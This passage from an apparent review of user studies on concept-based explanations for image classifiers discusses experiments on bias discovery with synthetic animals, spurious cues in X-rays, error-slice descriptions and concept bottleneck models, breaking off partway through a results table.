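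*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) compared the two forms. Participants correctly predicted 62.8% of the classifier's labels with a linear model of the concepts and 74.7% with a decision tree. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it is promising but not conclusive. Participants took about the same time with both. One drawback of a tree is that a wrong answer near the top sends a person down the wrong branch, whereas with a linear model a person can often make a mistake and still predict the right label.

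Another option is to let people choose which concepts to look at. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 people with varying technical and bird knowledge used interactive explanations, including concept-based ones, in a bird identification task. Interactivity gave them more control and helped them find relevant information quickly, which addresses the overload that a fixed list of 32 concepts creates. But people may look only at the concepts they already consider important. A user who expects a bedroom classifier to respond to beds has little reason to open the entry for "sky", even though that concept had one of the largest weights in the explanation with 37 concepts.

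## Finding biases in a synthetic animal classifier

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested people on two invented animals to avoid confusing what they learned from the explanation with what they already assumed. The two are hard to separate in a study with ordinary photographs because most people expect, for example, a bedroom classifier to respond to beds before they have seen any explanation.

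Their bias discovery test compares concept explanations with a much simpler baseline, pictures sorted by the classifier's output. This is a demanding comparison because people can find biases without any explanation method. For example, Twitter users looked at how the site's algorithm cropped their pictures and discovered that it favoured white people.

### Peeky and Stretchy

In his later dissertation on this work, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, Schüßler says that an earlier study with photographs of faces had problems because participants reasoned from what they already knew about faces. The photographs were replaced with pictures from a program that Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) had written for experiments with people and describe in *Two4Two*. It draws animals made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs always stays at its end of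 the spine. The other pair slides inwards in an animal called Peeky and outwards in one called Stretchy.

A number from 0 to 1 gives the position of the sliding legs. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so between 0.48 and 0.52 an animal is equally likely to be either. This overlap gives the classifier a reason to use other attributes as well, and Sixt and colleagues tied two of them to the class:

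- Colour runs from red to blue. Where the leg positions overlap, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Outside this range, colour gradually stops depending on the class.
- Block shape runs from cubes to spheres. Clear Peekies (below 0.45) have mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies (above 0.55) mostly round ones. In between, all shapes are equally common, so shape reveals nothing about the class that the legs don't.

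The colour of the background and the animal's posture (its rotation and bending) have no connection with the class.

A network doesn't necessarily learn every regularity in its training images, so the researchers also measured what their classifier had learned. They drew each animal twice with only one attribute changed, and compared the classifier's scores for the two pictures. A positive score means one animal and a negative score the other. If $\Delta a$ is the change in the attribute and $\Delta y$ the change in the score, they fitted the line

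$$\Delta y=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta a$$

and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\Delta y$ that the line accounts for. It is high when changing the attribute in one direction reliably pushes the score in one direction.

| Attribute changed | Label flips | Median change in score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
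| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Sixt and colleagues count leg position, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. The distinction between shape and posture depends entirely on $R^2$. Bending an animal flips its label almost as often as changing the shape of its blocks, and moves the score slightly more, but in no consistent direction. Using $R^2$ is a sensible way to define a bias, but a participant who called posture relevant because turning an animal can change its label wouldn't be entirely wrong.

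### Three grids of fifty pictures

All participants studied the same classifier, which was right on 96.7% of its test images. Each person saw one type of explanation, always as a grid of ten rows of five pictures.

The first group saw only ordinary pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. The column labels ran from "very certain" for one animal through "unsure" to "very certain" for the other. Anyone who can run a classifier can make this kind of grid. To find a bias, a person looks for what the pictures in a column share and what changes across a row.

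The second group saw counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the classifier to score it differently. These were possible because the classifier is an invertible network, which can turn its activations back into a picture. If $\varphi$ is the network and $z=\varphi(x)$ the activations for image $x$, the score is $w^{\mathsf T}z+b$ for fixed weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Adding $\alpha w$ to the activations changes the score by $\alpha w^{\mathsf T}w$, and running the network backwards produces the altered picture:

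$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w)$$

For example, a network with two activations might have $w=(1,2)$ and $b=0$. A picture with $z=(2,-2)$ would score $2-4=-2$. Adding $\alpha w$ with $\alpha=0.6$ changes the activations to $(2.6,-0.8)$ and raises the score by $0.6\times 5=3$ to 1, which flips the label. Each row of the counterfactual grid showed one animal at five such scores, so it gradually turned from one type into the other.

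The third group saw concepts that the researchers had found through matrix factorisation, the technique behind CRAFT. They extracted ten concepts from a layer about halfway through the classifier and kept the five that correlated most with its score. Each concept had two rows of five pictures, one row for each direction of its influence, with the regions that corresponded to the concept highlighted. The concepts had no names. The rows weren't labelled "more Peeky" or "more Stretchy" either, because the correlations were so weak that some Stretchies would have appeared in a Peeky row.

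### Tutorials, checks and exclusions

Sixt and colleagues preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting its data. They expected counterfactuals to work better than the sorted pictures, and concepts to work worse. In a preliminary study with 50 people, they had checked that the sorted pictures left room for improvement. Of the 43 people whose answers they analysed, 86% recognised that leg position mattered, but only 49% recognised that colour did.

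Participants came from Prolific and had to have an academic degree and speak fluent English. They watched three videos, each under four minutes, about the animals, machine learning and their assigned type of explanation. The example explanations in the videos showed different biases from those in the experiment. A written summary and comprehension questions followed each video, and anyone who failed the same set of questions twice had to leave. Participants then rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier and justified each answer in writing. They received a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer.

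In the main study, the researchers automatically excluded 145 people, mostly for reasons such as failed tests or skipped videos, and replaced them until each group had 80 members. Two annotators then read the written answers and removed another 48 people who had copied and pasted text or seriously misunderstood the task, leaving 192 of the 240.

The second round of exclusions was uneven. It removed 21 people from the concept group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 9 from the group with sorted pictures. Annotators who read comments about highlighted regions could also have guessed which explanation the writer had seen. But the exclusions can't account for the main result. Even if all 21 people removed from the concept group had answered every question correctly, the average for that group would have been

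$$\frac{59\times 32.2\%+21\times 100\%}{80}\approx 50\%.$$

If all 9 people removed from the group with sorted pictures had got everything wrong, that group would still have averaged 72%.

### Counterfactuals about level, concepts below chance

The table shows the share of correct answers. Guessing gives 50%.

| | Sorted pictures (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
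| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The paper's text gives the overall figure for concepts as 31.7%, but the five attribute scores average 32.2%.

Counterfactuals didn't do significantly better overall than sorted pictures. The gap was 3.7 points, and the score for sorted pictures alone differed by more than that between the two studies (it was 73.4% in the preliminary one). Counterfactuals did help people recognise the importance of leg position and colour, though these comparisons were not preregistered. In his thesis, Sixt (2024) calls the benefit of explanations in this study "only a partial improvement".

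The counterfactual group was worse at recognising that the background was irrelevant, because it also changed very slightly in the altered pictures. A second network, trained to read attribute values from pictures, measured an average change of 0.045 in the background, compared with 0.662 in leg position, but 21 people noticed the background change and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. The size of a visible change is also not a reliable guide to how much an attribute matters to the classifier. Block shape changed more than colour in these pictures (0.624 compared with 0.440), although the classifier relies more on colour.

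Another reason colour was difficult is that some participants expected a relevant attribute to hold in every picture, so a single blue Stretchy made them rule colour out. Most of them missed the colour bias, whichever explanation they had seen. Participants who thought in terms of likelihood handled exceptions better.

### Why people did worse than guessing

The concept group's answers were far from random. In this group, 81% called the background relevant and 68% called posture relevant, although neither is. Only 46% called leg position relevant, and only 32% called colour relevant, the same share as for shape, although all three are. A general tendency to call everything relevant or irrelevant can't explain this, because answering "relevant" five times gets 60% of the answers right and answering "irrelevant" five times gets 40% right.

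Sixt and colleagues had predicted the difficulty with colour and shape. If one concept responds to red animals and another to round ones, both highlight the animal, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. One participant noticed that some rows highlighted the animal but not the background, and concluded that the reason could be colour, shape or rotation, which the display gave no way to tell apart.

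But this ambiguity should only push people towards guessing, and so towards a score of 50%. To score 32%, they must have consistently drawn the wrong conclusion from what they saw. The comments suggest how this happened. Thirty-eight participants expected the highlighting to cover a relevant attribute completely and consistently. One ruled out leg position because they expected only the legs and spine to be highlighted, whereas every picture had "minimally the entire animal highlighted". But leg position is a relation between the legs and the spine, so it could still be relevant when the whole animal is highlighted.

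The background, by contrast, has its own pixels, so any highlighting outside the animal looks like evidence for it. The concepts came from a layer that divides the picture into only 8 by 8 cells, so the highlighting probably spilled over the animal's edges. Twenty people in the concept group justified answers by how often they had seen evidence for an attribute, and they may have often seen what looked like evidence for the background.

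A scoring error that swapped right and wrong answers could also explain why this group scored below 50% on all five questions. There is no sign of such an error, and correcting it would raise the group's score to only 67.8%, still well below the 80.8% for sorted pictures.

### How far the result generalises

The experiment is strong evidence against the explanation it tested, but weaker evidence against discovered concepts in general, because these concepts were probably not very good. Their correlations with the classifier's score ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, so each concept alone accounted for 4% to 12% of the variation in the score (the square of its correlation). People who understood all five concepts perfectly might still have known little about the classifier.

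The researchers had also adapted the discovery method to an unusual network that produces negative activations. To do so, they had to drop the rule against negative values, even though that rule makes such concepts easier to interpret. In *ConSim*, the study with language models, two techniques without that rule ranked below giving no explanation.

The concept group also lacked information that the other groups had. The columns of the other two grids showed how certain the classifier was about each picture, and many participants used this in their reasoning, especially in the group with sorted pictures. The concept rows showed where a concept appeared but not which animal it counted towards. Sixt and colleagues argue that this was fair because they asked only whether an attribute mattered, not for which class. But the experiment still compared concepts with the classifier's outputs, so it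 can't show whether concepts would have helped people who saw both.

The participants were probably better prepared than most users, since they had academic degrees, three tutorials and a financial reason to be careful. Less educated people with less training seem unlikely to have read the same highlighting correctly either. It is less clear whether all the participants were non-experts. The researchers planned to ask about machine-learning expertise and compare accuracy by level, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

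Nobody needs to classify animals made of blocks, but Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that performs poorly on them would probably also perform poorly on natural images with overlapping attributes. In a photograph of a face, for instance, the same pixels carry information about race and gender. This argument is convincing for explanations that rely on highlighting, but it doesn't extend to biases that occupy their own region of the image, such as the snow in the husky test, where CRAFT's heatmaps helped people a great deal. The two results are compatible because highlighting can separate snow from a dog but can't separate an object's color from its shape.

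Schüßler regards the later experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues as a partial replication. They also found no clear advantage for concepts over example pictures, but they found no harm. However, their concepts had names, and people didn't have to interpret any highlighting.

Naming concepts might solve the problem of overlap. "Red" and "round" can correspond to different directions in a network's activations even when they occupy the same pixels, so TCAV could score each separately. But a user would have to think of testing both, and the animals' colour was the attribute that people tended to miss. Schüßler suggests that researchers next test concept bottleneck models, which would list colour and shape separately for every picture.

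Colour helps predict the class only when the leg position is ambiguous, so even people who found the colour bias may not have known when it would cause the classifier to make errors. Finding a bias also does not necessarily make people more cautious. In pilot studies, some participants judged a classifier fit for use although they knew it was biased.

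## Finding spurious cues and explaining mistakes

Participants in the animal experiment knew they were looking for biases and had five attributes to choose from. Someone debugging a real classifier usually has no such list and may not know anything is wrong. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations, including TCAV scores, help in that situation.

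### A hospital tag on an X-ray

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but has no meaningful connection with the task. Adebayo and colleagues planted three such cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. For example, they pasted a hospital's initials onto the hand X-rays of all children in the "pre-puberty" class. A network learning to estimate bone age could then rely on the tag instead of the bones.

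To measure how strongly each network relied on a cue, the researchers took images without the cue that the network had not assigned to the cue's class $j$, added the cue, and counted how many labels changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score}=P(\text{label with cue}=j\mid\text{label without cue}\neq j)$$

If the tag changes the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 such X-rays, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class.

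They then made three comparisons for each explanation method:

- Known cue: when a spurious network labels an image with the tag, does the explanation point to the tag?
- Cause for concern: do the explanations of a spurious and a normal network look alike for images without the tag? If so, a person who doesn't know about the tag gets no warning.
- False alarm: does the explanation point to the tag even when the network ignores it?

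For the hand X-rays, the TCAV concepts were parts that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and certain finger joints. When the researchers tested only those concepts, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. When they also tested the spurious cue as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur.

TCAV won't reveal that a network relies on the tag unless someone thinks to test for it. It tests each concept separately, and the scores don't add up to a fixed total, so an untested concept doesn't leave a noticeable gap. A network could rely on the tag for nearly every "pre-puberty" label and still have a high score for the wrist. A person who suspects the tag must also test it against the right class. Deciding that a cue is spurious also takes knowledge of the task, which a user without medical training may not have.

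Discovered concepts may not solve this problem. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation step on images with the planted cues, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur. ACE can hardly present the tag as a concept if it never isolates the tag as a segment.

Saliency maps often highlighted the tag even when the network did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to such false alarms, but this is hard to verify because their table shows no significant difference between normal and spurious networks on the false-alarm measure. By their definition, similar explanations for the two kinds of network are a sign of false alarms.

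*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues after all. It too compares explanations of networks with and without a cue. Someone debugging a single classifier has no version without the cue to compare it with, so a difference that a program can measure between two networks may not help them.

### Would people reject the faulty classifier?

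Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The participants were 51 machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50 people who were very familiar with the field, and 99 who had little or no familiarity with it. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

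| What participants saw | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning gave the spurious classifier a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV works for visible cues if people know about them, and that no method works if they don't.

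The warning may instead have made people stricter without making them better at telling the two classifiers apart. With TCAV, the median rating of the spurious classifier was one point below that of the normal one with or without the warning, and the warning lowered both medians by one point. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to confirm this. But even without a warning, people who saw TCAV scores or saliency maps doubted the spurious classifier more than those who saw only labels, so the explanations helped them somewhat.

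The ratings also don't reveal how well non-experts did, since they combine people with very different backgrounds.

### Describing the difference between two sets of images

Concept induction starts from the images a classifier has already sorted and searches for concepts that distinguish one set from another. In *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022) used about 1.86 million Wikipedia categories as candidate concepts. Their program links each object tag on an image, such as "oven", to a Wikipedia page, and then to the categories above that page.

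Let $P$ be the set of images to describe, $N$ the set to distinguish it from, and $O$ the background knowledge, which includes the categories and the tags. The ideal description $C$ follows from $O$ for every image in $P$ and for none in $N$:

$$O\models C(p)\ \text{for all }p\in P,\qquad O\not\models C(n)\ \text{for all }n\in N$$

A perfect description may not exist, so the program ranks the candidates. If a concept applies to $a$ images in $P$, misses $m$ others in $P$, and wrongly applies to $b$ images in $N$, its F1 score is

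$$F_1=\frac{2a}{2a+b+m}.$$

Suppose there are eight kitchens in $P$ and eight offices in $N$. "Cooking appliances" applies to seven kitchens and two offices, so it scores $14/17\approx 0.82$. "Kettles" applies to three kitchens and no offices, so it scores $6/11\approx 0.55$. But "rooms" applies to all sixteen images and scores $16/24\approx 0.67$, so it ranks above "kettles" even though it doesn't distinguish the two sets. People saw lists of up to seven concepts, so a few useless concepts could easily take up places on the list.

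The program describes which images the classifier grouped together. It never examines the classifier's activations, so its description may not match the classifier's reason for grouping them.

In their first experiment, Widmer and colleagues tested explanations of how two sets of images differed, without using a classifier. They made 45 pairs of image sets from different kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and parks, and asked 296 Mechanical Turk workers to choose the more accurate of two explanations. The explanations were written by people, generated by the program, or semi-random. To make the semi-random ones, the researchers shuffled the images between the two sets before running the program, so these explanations named things that were in the pictures but didn't separate the sets. Workers preferred human-written explanations to the program's 87% of the time and to semi-random ones 97% of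 the time. They preferred the program's explanations to semi-random ones 87% of the time.

The averages mask failures in 4 of the 45 pairs, where workers chose the semi-random explanation more often than the program's. For valleys and yards, they chose it 74 times out of 98.

### Matching explanations to past errors

The second experiment used a real classifier, a simple statistical model that predicted from an image's object tags whether the image showed a certain kind of scene, such as a kitchen. For each of 16 kinds of scene, Widmer and colleagues sorted the images into four sets. For kitchens, these were kitchens the model correctly labelled, kitchens it missed, other scenes it wrongly labelled as kitchens and other scenes it correctly rejected. The program and human raters then described the differences between these sets.

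The researchers showed 100 workers two sets of images and one explanation, and asked which set the explanation described. They report discriminability, or $d'$, which is 0 for guessing. For a person with no preference for either answer, the expected share of correct answers is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a $d'$ of 2 means about 84% correct. The table uses kitchens as the example for all 16 kinds of scene.

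| Sets to tell apart | Program's explanation ($d'$) | Human explanation ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchens missed, other scenes rejected | 2.06 | 15.31 |
| Kitchens recognised, other scenes mistaken for kitchens | 1.97 | 9.69 |
| Other scenes mistaken for kitchens, other scenes rejected | 1.74 | 3.05 |
| Kitchens recognised, kitchens missed | 1.68 | 3.83 |

With the program's explanations, $d'$ corresponds to between 80% and 85% correct, or somewhat less if workers favoured one of the answers, as Widmer and colleagues report. The largest values for human explanations mean only that people made very few mistakes, because even a $d'$ of 6 would imply about one mistake in 740 answers, and each condition had only 400. This experiment had no semi-random explanations, so the only baselines are guessing and the human explanations.

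The first two comparisons are also easier than they look. One set shows kitchens and the other doesn't, so a worker can match "ovens, sinks, cupboards" to the right set without learning anything about the classifier's mistakes. The last two are more informative because both sets show the same kind of scene, and there the scores were lower for both types of explanation. (The results table labels the last comparison as kitchens recognised against other scenes rejected, which would involve no errors. That should have been the easiest comparison of all, so the description in the paper's methods section, used here, is more likely to be right.)

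Widmer and colleagues suggest that their program could help analysts detect misclassified images, but the workers only matched ready-made explanations to errors that the researchers had already found and sorted. They did not explain the errors themselves or predict new ones. To use an explanation on a new photograph of an office, for example, a person would have to notice a microwave and realise that it might lead the classifier to label the office a kitchen.

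### What practitioners did with concepts

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine-learning practitioners do more of this work themselves. Each had an hour to decide whether a company could use a classifier for ten bird species and, if not, what to fix. The researchers had planted faults by choosing the training images selectively. For example, all gila woodpeckers in the training set appeared with a cactus, and all pine grosbeaks were red males, although the females are yellow.

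The practitioners used an interactive tool with saliency maps, error counts for each pair of species, and lists of concepts. The concepts came from SECA, a method in which crowd workers write down what they see in the highlighted regions and a program counts how often each answer occurs with each label. For example, an entry could show that cacti appear in 20% of the images labelled "gila woodpecker" and that only 25% of those labels are right. TCAV scores don't include this kind of information about mistakes.

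Two thirds of the practitioners succeeded, and on average they found 3.5 faults with a suitable fix for each. Five participants scanned the lists of concepts and quickly became suspicious of entries such as "cactus" and "water", which shouldn't identify a bird. Others used the concepts to make sense of saliency maps, because they didn't know which parts of a bird mattered. But all except one preferred pictures to text, and only half searched for particular concepts. All participants had every type of explanation at once, with no comparison group that had none, so the study can't show how much the concepts contributed.

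Some explanations also misled people. One participant decided from a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour, found more images that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking. Until the researchers prompted them, many participants didn't consider that the classifier could rely on the wrong feature even for a species it identified accurately.

These practitioners had the opposite expertise to the eye doctor in the TCAV study. They knew machine learning but not birds, and the tool included a page on the features an expert would use. They contributed knowledge of how classifiers fail, such as the idea that a background shared by all training images of a species can become a shortcut. Even in this group, some participants found at most one fault because they lacked experience with computer vision and didn't know where to start. People without any machine-learning training would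 probably find it harder still. Their task is also different, since they can't collect better training images and only need to know whether to believe a label.

### Do descriptions of error groups predict new errors?

Slice discovery algorithms search for groups of similar images on which a classifier often fails. A person can then describe a group in words, such as "broccoli on pizza", and expect the classifier to fail often on other images that fit the description. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such expectations are correct.

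They showed 15 computer-science students groups of images containing an object, such as a train or a giraffe, that a network often failed to detect. Each student described 12 groups, which gave 180 descriptions. The researchers then collected a new sample of images matching each description and calculated

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy on the object overall}-\text{accuracy on matching images}.$$

A description counted as correct if the network's detection rate for objects that fit it was more than 20 percentage points below the rate for all objects of that class. For example, if the network detects 70% of all trains but only 33% of trains that fit the description, the gap is 37 points and the description counts as correct.

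Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for groups from an algorithm called Domino, 49% for another called PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random collections was significant.

How well a description fitted the group didn't indicate whether it was correct. Among descriptions of the algorithms' groups that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. This can happen because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a network misses 30% of trains in snow, the same share as in other weather. An algorithm could still collect 20 snowy photographs in which the network missed the train. "Trains in snow" would fit all 20, even though snow doesn't make the network more likely to miss a train. The students also often disagreed, and all three who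 saw the same group gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups.

This comes much closer to predicting errors than matching explanations to past errors does, because the researchers checked each description on other images. But the students all had some machine-learning training, and they never had to apply their descriptions to individual photographs.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested ready-made descriptions with 225 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers identified birds, satellite images or fake hotel reviews alone, with a simulated AI's answers, or with those answers and occasional warnings based on the descriptions. A warning might be that the AI confuses two species 80% of the time. The AI got 8 of 30 items wrong, and 7 of those errors were among the 10 items that carried a warning.

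For two similar species of woodpecker, workers who saw only the AI's answers did worse than those working alone, and the warnings removed this disadvantage. They brought no such benefit for the other group of birds, the satellite images or the reviews with warnings. For birds and reviews, overall accuracy was significantly higher with warnings than without any AI, but it was not significantly higher than with the AI's answers alone in any of the three tasks.

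The warnings appeared next to the items they applied to, so workers didn't have to recognise risky images themselves. In the bird and satellite tasks, the warnings named classes that the AI confused, not visual concepts. The experiment therefore shows that non-experts can sometimes act on a warning, but it doesn't show that they can tell from a concept description when a warning is needed.

Newer tools write the descriptions automatically, and the results can be hard to use. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) includes Domino's descriptions of weak groups in a collection of celebrity photographs, such as "kate moss photo of a person". One of the five groups wasn't weak, since its error rate was 5.0%, compared with about 5.6% for the whole collection. *VISLIX* (2025) lets experts correct such descriptions, for example by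 changing "red bus" to "bus". *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes each group in five words, ranked by importance.

Evaluations of these tools rarely test whether users can predict a classifier's errors. In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), all four participants, who were machine-learning practitioners, preferred the tool to its predecessor on every criterion. A direct test would give non-experts a description of an error group, then show them new photographs without warnings and ask which ones the classifier will get wrong.

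In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) connect the descriptions more closely to the classifier by using a concept bottleneck model. Their method groups wrongly labelled images by the model's concept predictions and names the concepts that best characterise each group, such as "dark skin" for a set of missed melanomas. They test how well it recovers known biases in benchmark datasets. They assume that systematic errors start with wrong concept predictions, so the method doesn't cover cases where the model gets every concept right but the label wrong.

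## Making decisions with a concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes its label from a list of concepts that people can see and edit. If its mistakes begin with wrongly predicted concepts, people should be able to prevent some of those mistakes by correcting the concepts. Koh and colleagues reported that such edits made a CBM more accurate, but a program made all the edits.

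That program had several advantages over a person. It had the annotated value of every concept, so it never missed an error or replaced a correct value with a wrong one. It also didn't have to work out which concepts to correct. For the knee X-rays, the researchers had used separate X-rays to find the most useful order of corrections, and the program followed that order for every patient. For the birds, a single query supplied the values for a whole group of attributes, such as all those describing wing colour. The program also didn't judge the model's new label. The simulation measured how often that label was right, whereas a person can look at it and still choose another.

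Koh and colleagues thought a radiologist working with a CBM might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would require more careful studies with people. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, call it unrealistic to assume that people can tell when a correction is needed and always make the right one. Experiments with real users have since tested both assumptions.

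### Blackjack with a model's advice

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played Blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to 21 points without going over. Most were university staff or students, and none played professionally. A CBM used a picture of the cards to predict concepts, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and then recommended a move. The player then chose to take another card, stop or surrender. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide.

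Each participant played one game alone and 14 with a model. Half had an accurate model, which recommended the correct move for 98.9% of its test images. The others had a weaker model, which was right for 81.3% because the researchers had trained it on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. Within each half, one group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the concepts, a third could change the concepts with sliders, and a fourth had sliders and saliency maps. Each group had about 13 people. The table shows the average share of correct moves.

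| What participants had | Accurate model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Recommendation and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, never used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, used at least once | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, sliders never used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

In the game without a model, participants made the correct move 74.4% of the time. Seeing the concepts improved accuracy compared with seeing only the recommendation ($p=0.042$). This test was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in the expected direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The people with sliders saw the same concepts, but none of their subgroups came close to 91% with the accurate model. Either the sliders distracted them or the 91% was partly luck.

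With the accurate model, every group would have done far better by copying the recommendations. Furby and colleagues suggest that some players had their own strategies, which differed from the guide. With the weaker model, people who used the sliders did slightly better than they would have by copying, judging by the model's accuracy on its test images. But these subgroups are very small, and the people in them chose to use the sliders.

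Only 23 of the 52 people with sliders moved one. They made 243 changes, about four on each move where they intervened, which implies they intervened on about 60 moves in 728 games. Only 29 of the changes altered the recommendation. The paper's results table says people who intervened averaged 83.3% accuracy and everyone else 84.7%, but the figures must have been swapped, because every subgroup that intervened averaged at least 83.4%. Either way, the difference was not significant.

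### Agreement that looks like trust

Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust. Players who saw the concepts agreed with the recommendation more often than players who saw only the recommendation (84.5% vs. 79.8% for the accurate model, and 73.9% vs. 70.4% for the weaker one). Players also agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had intervened, compared with 77.1% of other moves. Since accuracy didn't rise significantly, the researchers warn that interventions can lead to misplaced trust.

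The 86.7% figure is a poor measure of trust, though, because it counts a match with either the original recommendation or one that appeared after a change. On the 60 moves where players intervened, they agreed with the original recommendation 46 times (76.7%), almost the same rate as on other moves, and with the final recommendation 50 times (83.3%). A player who wants to stop, and moves the sliders until the model recommends stopping, ends up agreeing with the model without trusting it any more.

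The second study by Furby and colleagues gives better evidence of misplaced trust. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten skin images of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The CBM used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on seven of the ten. All participants could change the concepts, and half also had saliency maps.

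The participants were right 78.3% of the time, which is better than the 70% they would have scored by copying the model. They agreed with its original label 77.5% of the time. With two possible diagnoses, these figures are enough to work out roughly how they treated right and wrong labels. If $a$ is the share of right labels they accepted and $r$ the share of wrong labels they rejected, then

$$0.7a+0.3r=0.783,\qquad 0.7a+0.3(1-r)=0.775,$$

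which gives $a\approx 90\%$ and $r\approx 51\%$. Even specialists with an editable list of clinical concepts accepted about half of the model's mistakes. They might have misjudged the same images without the model, however, and the study had no unaided group to check this. It had no group with labels alone either, so it can't show whether the concepts helped.

Participants agreed with the original label on 65.6% of the images where they intervened, compared with 81.8% of the other images. Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions helped people adjust their trust, because 65.6% is close to the model's accuracy of 70%. But people probably intervened because they already doubted the label. They could also have agreed with the model about as often as it was correct without agreeing on the right images. The seven participants who intervened were about as accurate as the other five (78.6%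 and 78.0%).

The participants' changes mostly made the list of concepts more accurate, but they did not make the model's label more accurate. The simulation had led people to expect that the label would improve too. Furby and colleagues think the model weighted the concepts differently than people would, so participants corrected concepts that mattered to them but had little influence on the label.

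In Blackjack, changes to the accurate model's concepts tended to make its recommendations worse, as expected, since there was almost nothing to correct. Changes to the weaker model's concepts improved its recommendations or left them as good as before.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues criticise the Blackjack study for its small groups and its sliders, which let people set a yes-or-no concept to a value in between. Their two experiments were much larger and included a group without any help. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether a photographed bird was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The email classifier worked on text rather than images, but both experiments followed the same design, so together they compare a familiar task with one that most people don't know.

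The participants were native English speakers in the UK, recruited through Prolific. About a third said they had studied how AI systems work, for example in an online course, but only nine people in each experiment built such systems, so nearly all were non-experts in machine learning. They were familiar with emails but presumably not with sparrows.

The researchers assigned each person to one of four levels of support:

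- no support
- the model's label
- the label and six concepts, in blue boxes (detected) or grey ones (not detected)
- the same display with boxes that people could click to change a concept and see the new label

The researchers limited the list to six concepts because people find long lists hard to use. For emails, the concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". The researchers also removed the senders' addresses so that people couldn't rely on a cue the model didn't have. This probably made the concepts more useful than they would be in a real inbox, where a strange address often reveals a fraud.

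Each participant judged ten items without feedback. The model was right about eight and wrong about two, so anyone who copied every label would score 80%. The instructions warned people with AI support that the system could make mistakes. The five most accurate people in each group received a £5 bonus.

| Correct answers | No support | Label only | Concepts | Clickable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
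| **Emails, all ten** | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
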